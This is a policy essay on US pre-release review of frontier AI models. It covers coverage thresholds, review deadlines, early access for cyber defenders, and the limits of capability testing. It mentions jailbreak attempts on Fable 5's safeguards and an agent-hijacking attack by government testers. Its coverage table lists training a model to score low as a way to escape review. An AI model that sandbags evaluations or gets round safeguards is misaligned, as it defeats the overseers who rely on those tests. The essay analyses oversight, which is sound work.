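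Executive Order 14409 and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nate Moran of Texas, both use measured capability, which is closest to the actual danger. Mowshowitz calls this kind of threshold tricky but great in theory. One difficulty is that nobody can measure a model's abilities until most of the training is done. Another is that results depend on how testers run the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of scores in which most models ran at their highest effort setting, some with safeguards and some without. On one hacking benchmark in the table, CyScenarioBench, each company's scores come from a different set of tasks, so the 61.7% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber do not show that the two are equally good. A government benchmark with one set of tasks would avoid that problem, but it would still have to specify the effort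 setting, the tools and the number of attempts. A developer that did not know those settings could not reproduce the result.

A fixed capability threshold also covers more models as time passes. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% without safeguards, above Mythos 5.1. If the government had set a 60% threshold to catch Mythos 5.1, it would now be reviewing Anthropic's everyday model too. Officials could raise the threshold, but then models as capable as the first one it covered would launch without review. That may be acceptable, but only if defenders have already had months to prepare for that level of ability.

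The last option is to cover whatever is "state of the art". This rule never needs updating, because it always covers the leading models. But to apply it, a developer must know how good its competitors' models are, including unreleased ones. A model might be subject to review in March but not in May, only because a rival released a better one in April. The easiest way for a developer to avoid review is to stay slightly behind the leader, with a model that can still be dangerous.

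| Coverage rule | Can a developer tell in advance? | How it might escape | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Distillation, more efficient training, more computing at the time of use | Misses efficient models and catches ordinary ones |
| Company spending | Yes, from its own accounts | Affiliates, accounting categories | Needs indexing; misses cheap but capable models |
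| Measured capability | Only late in training, and only if it knows the test | Training the model to score low | Covers more models unless officials raise the line |
| "State of the art" | Not reliably, since it depends on rivals | Staying just behind the leader | Stays with the leaders and drops models that remain dangerous |

A government could combine two of these rules. It would publish a threshold for compute or spending, so that most companies would know they can ignore the review and the rest would know to prepare. It would then use a capability test to decide which of the remaining models to examine in full. Small developers would get certainty at almost no cost. The government would need to revise the threshold regularly, and it would want some power to call in models below it, because an efficient small developer could still build a model that warrants review without reaching the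 threshold.

### The definition in the August framework

The order leaves the threshold to a classified benchmark, and the unpublished framework adds its own criteria. People briefed at the White House on August 4 told Axios that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities, and poses a risk to national security. They said the framework does not clearly define either "state of the art" or a national security risk. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* for *The Wall Street Journal*, describes the coverage more narrowly, as closed American models that performance benchmarks show to be state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking.

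The two accounts may describe the same text, but a developer would draw different conclusions from them. A model that was exceptional at biology and mediocre at hacking might pose a national security risk without being state of the art in cybersecurity. On Ramkumar's account, the review would not cover it. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, which also suggests that the model would not be covered.

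Ramkumar's sources expected the definition to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. They also warned that developers and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently. The phrase leaves Meta's status unclear. The company attended the meeting where officials explained the framework, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026).

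The order lets a developer who is unsure whether a model is covered consult the government while the model is still under development. Axios reported that companies wanted answers early, but officials also encouraged them to share models as close to public release as possible. Both positions make sense, because an unfinished model may score well below the final one, while an answer in the last month before release is of little use for planning. The government could give a provisional answer during development that would bind it unless the finished model scored much higher, but nobody has reported that the framework provides for this.

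### Leaving out open models

The clearest part of the definition is its exclusion of open models. That exclusion comes from the framework, since the order as printed in the Federal Register does not distinguish between open and closed models. Axios' sources added that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after developers release them.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) observes that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, which are the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that come close to the American frontier. But a voluntary review was never likely to reach those companies, because a Chinese developer has little reason to submit an unreleased model to a process in which the NSA decides what counts. The exclusion matters more for American developers of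 open models, such as Nvidia.

If the government excludes open models from review, its testers can still download each one on the day it is released and examine it without anyone's cooperation. However, they lose the weeks before release, which are especially valuable for open models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when officials became alarmed about it, but nobody can switch off an open model after thousands of people have copied its files, so only a review before release can change the outcome.

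Still, excluding open models from review spares developers who are trying to catch up. It also does little harm as long as open models trail closed models that have already been reviewed, because defenders then know what abilities to prepare for. This argument fails if an open model is the first to reach a dangerous level of ability. A rule that exempted open models only while they were less capable than closed models already on sale would keep most of the benefit and require review in that case.

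Smaller developers are not sure the exemption helps them. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily or what doing so would mean, and some feared that customers would move to closed models that the government had reviewed. The exemption also may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials at the August 4 meeting said an extension to open models was under consideration. An open-model developer starting a long training run that week could not know whether the review would cover the resulting model.

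### What a model has to satisfy

A developer may be certain that its model is covered and still not know what it has to do. This is the first of Dean Ball's two arguments against the June 2026 arrangement. In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, he complains that even the administration did not know what it required of a model as capable as Mythos.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Ball expects the White House to refuse approval by default until it has rules. This is plausible because officials who approve a model without a standard to point to will take the blame if someone misuses it, and a decision to wait is hard to prove wrong.

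The default was weaker than Ball feared. Mowshowitz had predicted that the government would let the models through after some delay because holding them back would be too painful, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by July 9. But neither clearance produced a public standard. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5 referred to "appropriate safeguards", and Sam Altman referred to "many changes" in GPT-5.6. A third developer could not have built a test plan from either phrase, so Ball's first argument still applied after the delays ended.

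The order's threshold determines only which models the government reviews. A score above it indicates that a model is powerful, but officials still need a standard for judging whether the developer has done enough in response. The drafters had a reason to omit one, since a purely voluntary process with no approval at the end doesn't need a standard for passing. But once the government began stopping and clearing models, developers needed to know the grounds for its decisions.

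Fable 5 shows how much depends on the wording of a standard. At its launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. If the standard had been "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours", Fable 5 would have met it. The narrow jailbreak that Amazon's researchers later found would not have changed that result, and officials would have had to explain why they were acting anyway. Under a stricter standard that counted partial progress, Fable 5 might have stayed off the market until Anthropic had strengthened it. Either rule would have given Anthropic something to work toward before June 9. (How much such tests can detect is a separate matter, as is whether the government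 should publish the standard or share it only with developers.)

Ball suggests starting from the safety frameworks that developers already write and from the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. This would produce a standard quickly, but the companies under review would have written much of it. A government that did this would at least need to add its own minimum requirements for the model abilities it cares about most.

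### What a delay costs

Ball also argues that each week of delay uses up part of the short period when a new model earns the most (quoted in Willison, 2026). He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he has a stake in one of the companies that such delays affect. The size of the effect can be estimated without relying on him.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, 153 days later. BGR records review lengths of 14, 30 and 90 days from the debate over the order. If a review of one of these lengths had delayed Fable 5 but not Fable 5.2, the results would have been as follows.

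| Length of review | Share of the 153 days | Days left on sale before Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 139 |
| 30 days | 20% | 123 |
| 90 days | 59% | 63 |

These shares are probably too low in one respect, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between the two models, so Fable 5 was its newest for less than 153 days. If Fable 5.1 had arrived halfway through that period, a 30-day review would have taken up 39% of Fable 5's time as the newest version, and a 90-day review would have taken up all of it. The upgrades were large enough to matter to customers. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and the price fell by a fifth.

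In other respects the table overstates the loss. If the government tests a model while the developer is still finishing its own tests, only the days after those tests end delay the launch. If every model waits the same 30 days, its successor is delayed equally and the earlier model keeps its full 153 days. The developer still pays interest on its investment for another month, but the larger damage comes from competitors who do not have to wait. These include foreign companies, developers of open models and anyone just below the threshold, so the narrower the coverage, the more a given delay costs the companies covered.

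Under the August framework, developers have less of their own work left to do during the review, because officials want models that are nearly ready for launch. Axios' sources also said that the models would sit in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. Nolan interprets this to mean that a company's own staff might be restricted from using its model while Washington evaluates it. Developers use unreleased models in their own research and programming, so a month without one could delay the next model as well as the one under review. Security reasons may justify the restriction, but comparing review periods of 14, 30 and 90 days doesn't account for its effect on development.

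### A certain month or a small chance of ten

Developers have to plan for the unpredictability of a delay as well as its length. Suppose one government takes 30 days to review every model, while another clears nine models in ten immediately and holds the tenth for 300 days. Both delays average 30 days, but the first never varies, while the second has a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 90 days.

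A company can plan around a certain one-month delay by finishing training earlier, booking computing capacity for the later date and telling customers when to expect the model. It cannot plan this way for a one-in-ten chance of a 300-day delay, because preparing for the delay would waste money nine times out of ten and ignoring it would occasionally be ruinous. Since 300 days is almost twice the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, a model delayed that long would, at that pace, be obsolete before it went on sale.

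The second system has a lower average loss. A model with 153 days to earn money can lose at most 153 selling days. Under the uncertain system, it has a 10% chance of losing them all, so the average loss is about 15 days, against 30 under the certain system. A very large developer might even prefer the uncertain system. With four launches a year, it would have a 34% chance of seeing at least one held, but its other products would keep earning. A startup with a single model has a 10% chance of losing everything, and its lenders and investors will charge for that risk. Unpredictable review therefore favors large companies even if the government treats every model alike.

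The Fable 5 shutdown gives some idea of how unpredictability affects a business. Because demand was hard to predict, Anthropic had planned to include the model in subscriptions through June 22 and charge extra from June 23. The shutdown lasted from June 12 to July 1, covering both dates. Those 19 days were 12% of the interval before Fable 5.2, less than a 30-day review would have taken. But on June 12, neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell whether the model would be gone for 19 days or 300.

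### What deadlines do to the quality of a review

A firm deadline would remove the 300-day case, but reviewers might rush to meet it. The best-known evidence on this comes from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, pharmaceutical companies pay fees toward the cost of review, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked at when the FDA approved new drugs and what happened to those drugs afterward. Daniel Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, which compares AI regulation with drug approval.

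Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The researchers found that, compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. These drugs also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing a dosage form.

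The direction of this effect is better supported than its size. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with either a slight increase or a very large one. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal that July. Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors in their data and maintained that the pattern held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and a different group of co-authors, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. It also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

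Haste may explain this, but reviewers may also settle the easy applications early and leave the difficult ones until the deadline forces a decision, in which case the later drugs would have been riskier anyway. If haste is to blame, a deadline for AI review should come with enough staff to meet it. If the difficult cases pile up at the end, AI reviewers need a way to take longer over a few of them without slowing the rest.

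The FDA's reviewers had months for each drug, whereas the executive order allows at most 30 days. A frontier model may also be harder to examine than a drug, and several developers may launch at about the same time. But a mistake about a closed model is easier to correct, because its developer can quickly change the safeguards for every user at once.

American merger review has a procedure for giving difficult cases more time. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. The government adjusts the size threshold every year in line with the economy, so it stays relevant longer than a fixed number would. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may complete the deal. If the agencies want to know more, they issue a "second request"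 for documents and data, which extends the waiting period until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. The government must then persuade a court if it wants to stop the merger.

In recent years the agencies have issued second requests in only about 2% of reported deals, but the whole investigation of those deals often takes close to a year. The system therefore resembles the gamble described above, with a short wait for nearly everyone and a very long one for a few. Companies tolerate it because they can largely predict which deals will get a second request. Antitrust law has public standards and decades of decided cases, so a lawyer can warn two direct competitors with a large combined market share to expect one. A small risk of a long delay does much less harm when a company can tell whether the risk applies to it.

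Merger review also shows how deadlines get extended. Companies facing a second request sometimes withdraw their notice and file again, which gives the agencies another 30 days, and they often agree to wait longer than the law requires to avoid a lawsuit. An AI developer that depends on the government's goodwill would come under similar pressure, and a legal time limit is less useful if developers are afraid to insist on it.

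### When silence should count as clearance

The order attaches no consequence to any test result or to the end of the 30 days. This is formally consistent with developers needing no permission, since they can launch whatever the testers find, or before the testers have found anything. But industry executives told *The Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterward. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". A developer that has heard nothing when the 30 days end faces similar uncertainty, because it is free to launch but doesn't know whether the government will object the next day.

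Other regulators differ on what happens when they miss a review deadline. If the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market, whereas a merger can go ahead once the agencies' deadline passes, although they can still sue later. An understaffed regulator therefore holds up the company under the FDA's rule and puts the public at risk under the merger rule. Which rule is better depends mainly on whether the government can still do something about a mistake.

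The developer of a closed model can usually correct a problem after release by adding a classifier, restricting some uses or withdrawing the model. If the government has not objected by the end of the review period, the model should therefore count as cleared, under a few conditions. The clock should start only when the developer has given the testers everything they need, including a version without safeguards if the rules require one. Reviewers should have a few days to declare a submission incomplete, and should not be able to restart the clock after that. Because this clearance means only that the government did not object in time, a company should not be able to advertise it as a finding that the model is safe, and the government should remain free to act on new evidence.

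The government should have to give an explicit answer, rather than approve by silence, when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model more capable than any earlier open-weight model. The government could not reverse a mistaken release. The developer should be able to insist on an answer by a fixed date. The same should apply when testers have reported a serious problem in writing but have not finished investigating it. A single extension of the deadline, with a stated reason and a final date, would deal with both cases. The present framework excludes open models, so the first case could arise only if officials expand the framework to cover them, as they were considering in August.

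A 30-day period with one possible 30-day extension would limit a review to 60 days, or 39% of the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. That would be a long delay, but if reviewers extended one case in ten, the average wait would be at most 33 days. A developer would also know before starting that its review could not take 300 days.

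## Early access for defenders and the choice of trusted partners

A review delays a model's release, but the delay can benefit everyone else if defenders use it to repair software. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to organizations that write or run important systems, and they use it to search their code for flaws. People check each reported flaw, because some are false or trivial, and send the real ones to the code's maintainers. The maintainers write patches that remove the flaws, and users install the patches. When the developer later releases the model widely, an attacker who searches the same code finds less to exploit.

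Defenders need the model before attackers get it, because repairing a system usually takes longer than attacking it. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that attackers used to be short of talent, since most skilled people do not want to be criminals. AI removes that limit for any group with enough money.

### When the head start runs out

The value of a head start depends on how fast partners find flaws, how fast patches reach users, and how soon attackers get a comparable model. Attackers may get one because the developer releases its model or because a rival developer catches up.

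Suppose partners with early access need a week to check and report each flaw the model finds. In May, Anthropic reported that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits about 45 days after a patch is released before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. If users need all of that time, they install the patch about 66 days after the model finds the flaw.

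| Attackers get a comparable model on | Last day to find a flaw and have a patch ready in time | Last day to find a flaw and have users install the patch in time |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 9 | None |
| Day 90 | Day 69 | Day 24 |
| Day 330 | Day 309 | Day 264 |

A patch that users have not installed can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Faster installation is therefore as useful as a longer delay. If users took 10 days to install patches instead of 45, partners with a 90-day head start could spend the first 59 days finding flaws instead of the first 24, and the launch would be no later.

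By this measure, the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was too short for even an average patch. Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, close to the 66 days in the example. Fable 5's safeguards also limited attackers' use of the model's hacking capabilities at launch.

When rivals will catch up is much less certain. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. The last row of the table roughly matches the later date. If China already has such models, a delay doesn't protect against its government, though it still holds off criminals who lack access.

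CSIS notes that GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the American rival OpenAI, could find similar flaws in the same spring as Mythos. One company's restraint gives little protection if another releases an equivalent model without safeguards, which is a reason for a government to coordinate releases.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The best evidence on the speed of repairs comes from Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older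 Claude model.

Those organizations were working on their own code. Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them as severe. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities rated severe and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were severe. By then Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

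Anthropic explained that many of its reports were recent and that it had probably missed patches released without a public notice. But it also acknowledged that maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some asked the company to slow down. The two-week average is probably too low, because it presumably includes only flaws already patched.

Anthropic estimated that its scan would yield nearly 3,900 severe flaws, or about four per project. At two weeks per patch, a maintainer who fixed four flaws one after another would need eight weeks. Some projects will have many more, and a project with 20 flaws would need 40 weeks, far longer than the 90 days that officials considered in May.

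The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, because they would help attackers. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with models on the market. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, but those simulations test the ability to attack systems more than the ability to find bugs.

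Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined the public ledger in which Anthropic lists its findings. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, but the main ledger contained 82 entries from CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, and 77 advisories from the software platform GitHub. Fixes without public notices could explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot confirm them. Separate lists of CVE entries and GitHub advisories had only 70 and 49. VulnCheck suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough, but still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

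Anthropic's May figures also do not show how many users installed the patch. A government that wanted to base the length of early access on evidence would need that number most.

The project has since grown. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic post, mentions about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, health care and communications.

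Partners lost the stronger Mythos 5 in the June shutdown and began to get it back 14 days later. On June 26, Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that the government would allow access for "a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". More than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, regained the model, as did Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had chosen the partners in April, but this time the Commerce Department approved them. The front page of the department's letter became public without the appendix that listed the partners. Anthropic's statement shows how officials selected partners, but it gave no figures for repairs that would show what the partners achieved.

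### The clearinghouse

Organizations that search the same popular code will often find the same flaws. Section 2(d) of the order therefore calls for a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts" scanning, so that partners do not duplicate each other's work. The clearinghouse must also validate findings, decide which repairs are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of patches. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, and the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline.

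Gold Eagle uses VINCE, a reporting platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can report a vulnerability there, and the program focuses on open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) cites CISA as saying that Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, validates them and removes duplicates. It supplements existing disclosure programs.

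The program's accomplishments are hard to judge. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities but did not say how many. It also did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it would take part. In August, experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

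That help would be useful. At a security conference the same month, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". But the Glasswing figures suggest that the main delay in repairs is the time people need to check reports and write patches. A system that collects reports faster gives those people more work, unless it also filters out enough bad reports to save them time or provides them with money and staff.

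Companies may also hesitate to contribute, because anyone who steals a report of an unrepaired flaw can use it in an attack. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had few details about the legal protection they would get. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing such information. In February, Congress extended that law only to September 30.

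The Linux Foundation runs an industry program called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard has launched another, Athena, with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. If these programs and Gold Eagle don't share their findings, they will duplicate each other's work, which the order was meant to prevent.

### Choosing the partners

Early access to a model is most valuable to organizations that can repair the flaws it helps them find. A company that makes widely used software can turn one finding into a patch for all its customers. A power company that finds a flaw in software it bought can report it and perhaps isolate the affected machines, but then it has to wait for the vendor. Most organizations that buy their software mainly need patches and a warning to install them quickly, although some have also written software of their own that they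 should check.

The order does not distinguish between these groups, but the function-based criteria that the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish could. NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA before publishing them. The criteria might require an applicant to show that it maintains software used in hospitals or operates part of the power grid.

Selecting partners by function alone would leave many candidates. Anthropic (2026) named JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and thousands of smaller banks do similar work. The criteria would also need to rank organizations, perhaps by how many people depend on their systems and whether they can repair them. They would need security requirements too, because attackers could get the model by breaking into a careless partner. If officials turned down a qualified organization, it could cite the published rule, though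 the order would give it no right to sue.

Published criteria would also reduce the risk of political favoritism, as in the example of the two party committees. The Center for American Progress also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested, releases its own. Criteria for partners would not prevent that, because they determine who receives a model early, not which models the government restricts.

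Favoritism among partners matters because a frontier model is useful for much more than security. A bank that receives one to check its code could also use it to develop products before its competitors have access. The order would not rule this out, since one of its stated purposes for early access is "secure innovation". Developers could reduce the advantage by signing contracts that limit early access to security work and by checking the logs.

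Developers may favor their own customers and investors when they choose partners, but an organization that Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI, which has its own group of partners, called Daybreak. If the government kept one list for all developers, a rejected organization would have no alternative. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that a role in choosing partners gives the executive branch "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies.

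### Small organizations and foreign governments

Few of the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities the order is meant to help have staff who could run a frontier model and check its findings. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could be especially valuable to such operators and to local governments. CSIS wants Congress to fund security work by small businesses, local utilities and the open-source community. A small water company may benefit more from money to hire a technician than from a place on the partner list.

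Models already on the market can also help defenders. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used its publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The company also lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the usual safeguards. These measures do not require anyone to choose a hundred favored institutions, but finding the most sophisticated flaws still requires stronger models.

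Foreign governments and companies are in a weaker position than American ones. Anthropic planned to expand Glasswing together with the US and allied governments, but the June 26 approval covered only American organizations. In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A European hospital still benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, but American partners have little reason to check software that a European government wrote for its own tax office. Sharing a model with more countries gives thieves and spies more places to steal it from, so an allied government might have to meet the same security requirements as an American partner.

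### Whether a republic can restrict access at all

In the essay that Mowshowitz summarizes, Dean Ball argues that restricted access is fundamentally incompatible with a democratic republic and makes bad futures more likely. If frontier models become an important source of wealth and political influence, officials who decide who may use them will have power over the citizens who are supposed to hold those officials accountable. Ball also thinks that only wide release will let people solve these models' problems and gain their benefits. Developers would probably start with safeguards that are too conservative and adjust them as they learned.

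Mowshowitz agrees with most of Ball's account but considers some restriction at the exact frontier "inevitable and necessary", and is more optimistic than Ball that a good version can exist. Others argue that better AI will eventually favor defenders, so wide access makes everyone safer. Mowshowitz doubts this because attackers can use automated tools to concentrate on one target. Even if it proves true, defenders will be exposed until they have made their repairs.

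Much of this disagreement depends on how well safeguards work. Ball's conservative safeguards would limit what everyone can do with a model, while a list of trusted partners restricts access to it. If safeguards work, a company can release the protected model to the public immediately and reserve only the unprotected version for trusted partners. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On May 22, eighteen days before that launch, it had said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

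If safeguards do not work, defenders may need exclusive access for a while, and Ball's objection becomes stronger the longer that access lasts. The order sets no time limit on the partners' stage. One remedy would be an end date that officials could extend only by showing that users were still installing patches for severe flaws.

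## What testing before release can show

Officials rely on tests that last days or weeks to decide whether to hold a model back, send it to defenders first or leave the launch to the developer. A test can show that a model can break into a network, because the testers can watch it do so. Showing that a model cannot is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers ran out of time, computing power or ideas.

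### What testers receive

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and outside testers may get one before the final version exists. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A version without it, known as helpful-only, mostly answers dangerous questions instead of refusing. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the version that customers will get, along with its classifiers.

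Other kinds of access vary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only versions and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

Testers described much worse conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some now get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research nonprofit METR, thinks these limits exist because AI companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

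*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggested that developers might agree to let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. That is probably enough time for automated hacking tests, which can run day and night. A trial that requires recruiting biologists would need to start earlier, on a less finished model.

### What they measure

Hacking is the easiest ability to score, because an exploit either works or doesn't. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other tests, such as ExploitBench, give partial credit. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and divides the path from a simple crash to full control into 16 markers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards reached 10.75 markers on average, compared with 5.56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for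 GPT-5.5.

Because testers cannot let anyone build a biological or chemical weapon, they measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at planning or related tasks with the model than without it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model, three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but groups this small give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

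Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. But six teams are too few to rule out that specialists still have an advantage. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could speed up an expert weapons team but could not replace most world-class experts. It called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models, and another reviewer could have reached a different conclusion from the same results.

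Methods for such studies are still at an early stage. NIST has acknowledged that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. It published a draft guide to automated benchmarks in early 2026 and says a draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Testers measure safeguards by trying to get past them. They can also run an ordinary hacking benchmark with the safeguards on and count how many runs are flagged. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after 27 turns on average. In those runs, the model was only trying to solve the benchmark. An attacker would disguise the request, so the result does not show how well the classifiers resist a deliberate jailbreak.

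### What the tests have found

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and published the test design and results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each task tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

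AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the entire network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

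Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment.

The successful attacks are also limited as evidence. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

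AISI then received a newer snapshot of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Small differences between such scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability. If the two Mythos snapshots were equally good at The Last Ones, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer snapshot is really better.

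CAISI's findings about American models have mostly become public through the companies. In 2025, it found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But CAISI's researchers combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that work also led to repairs.

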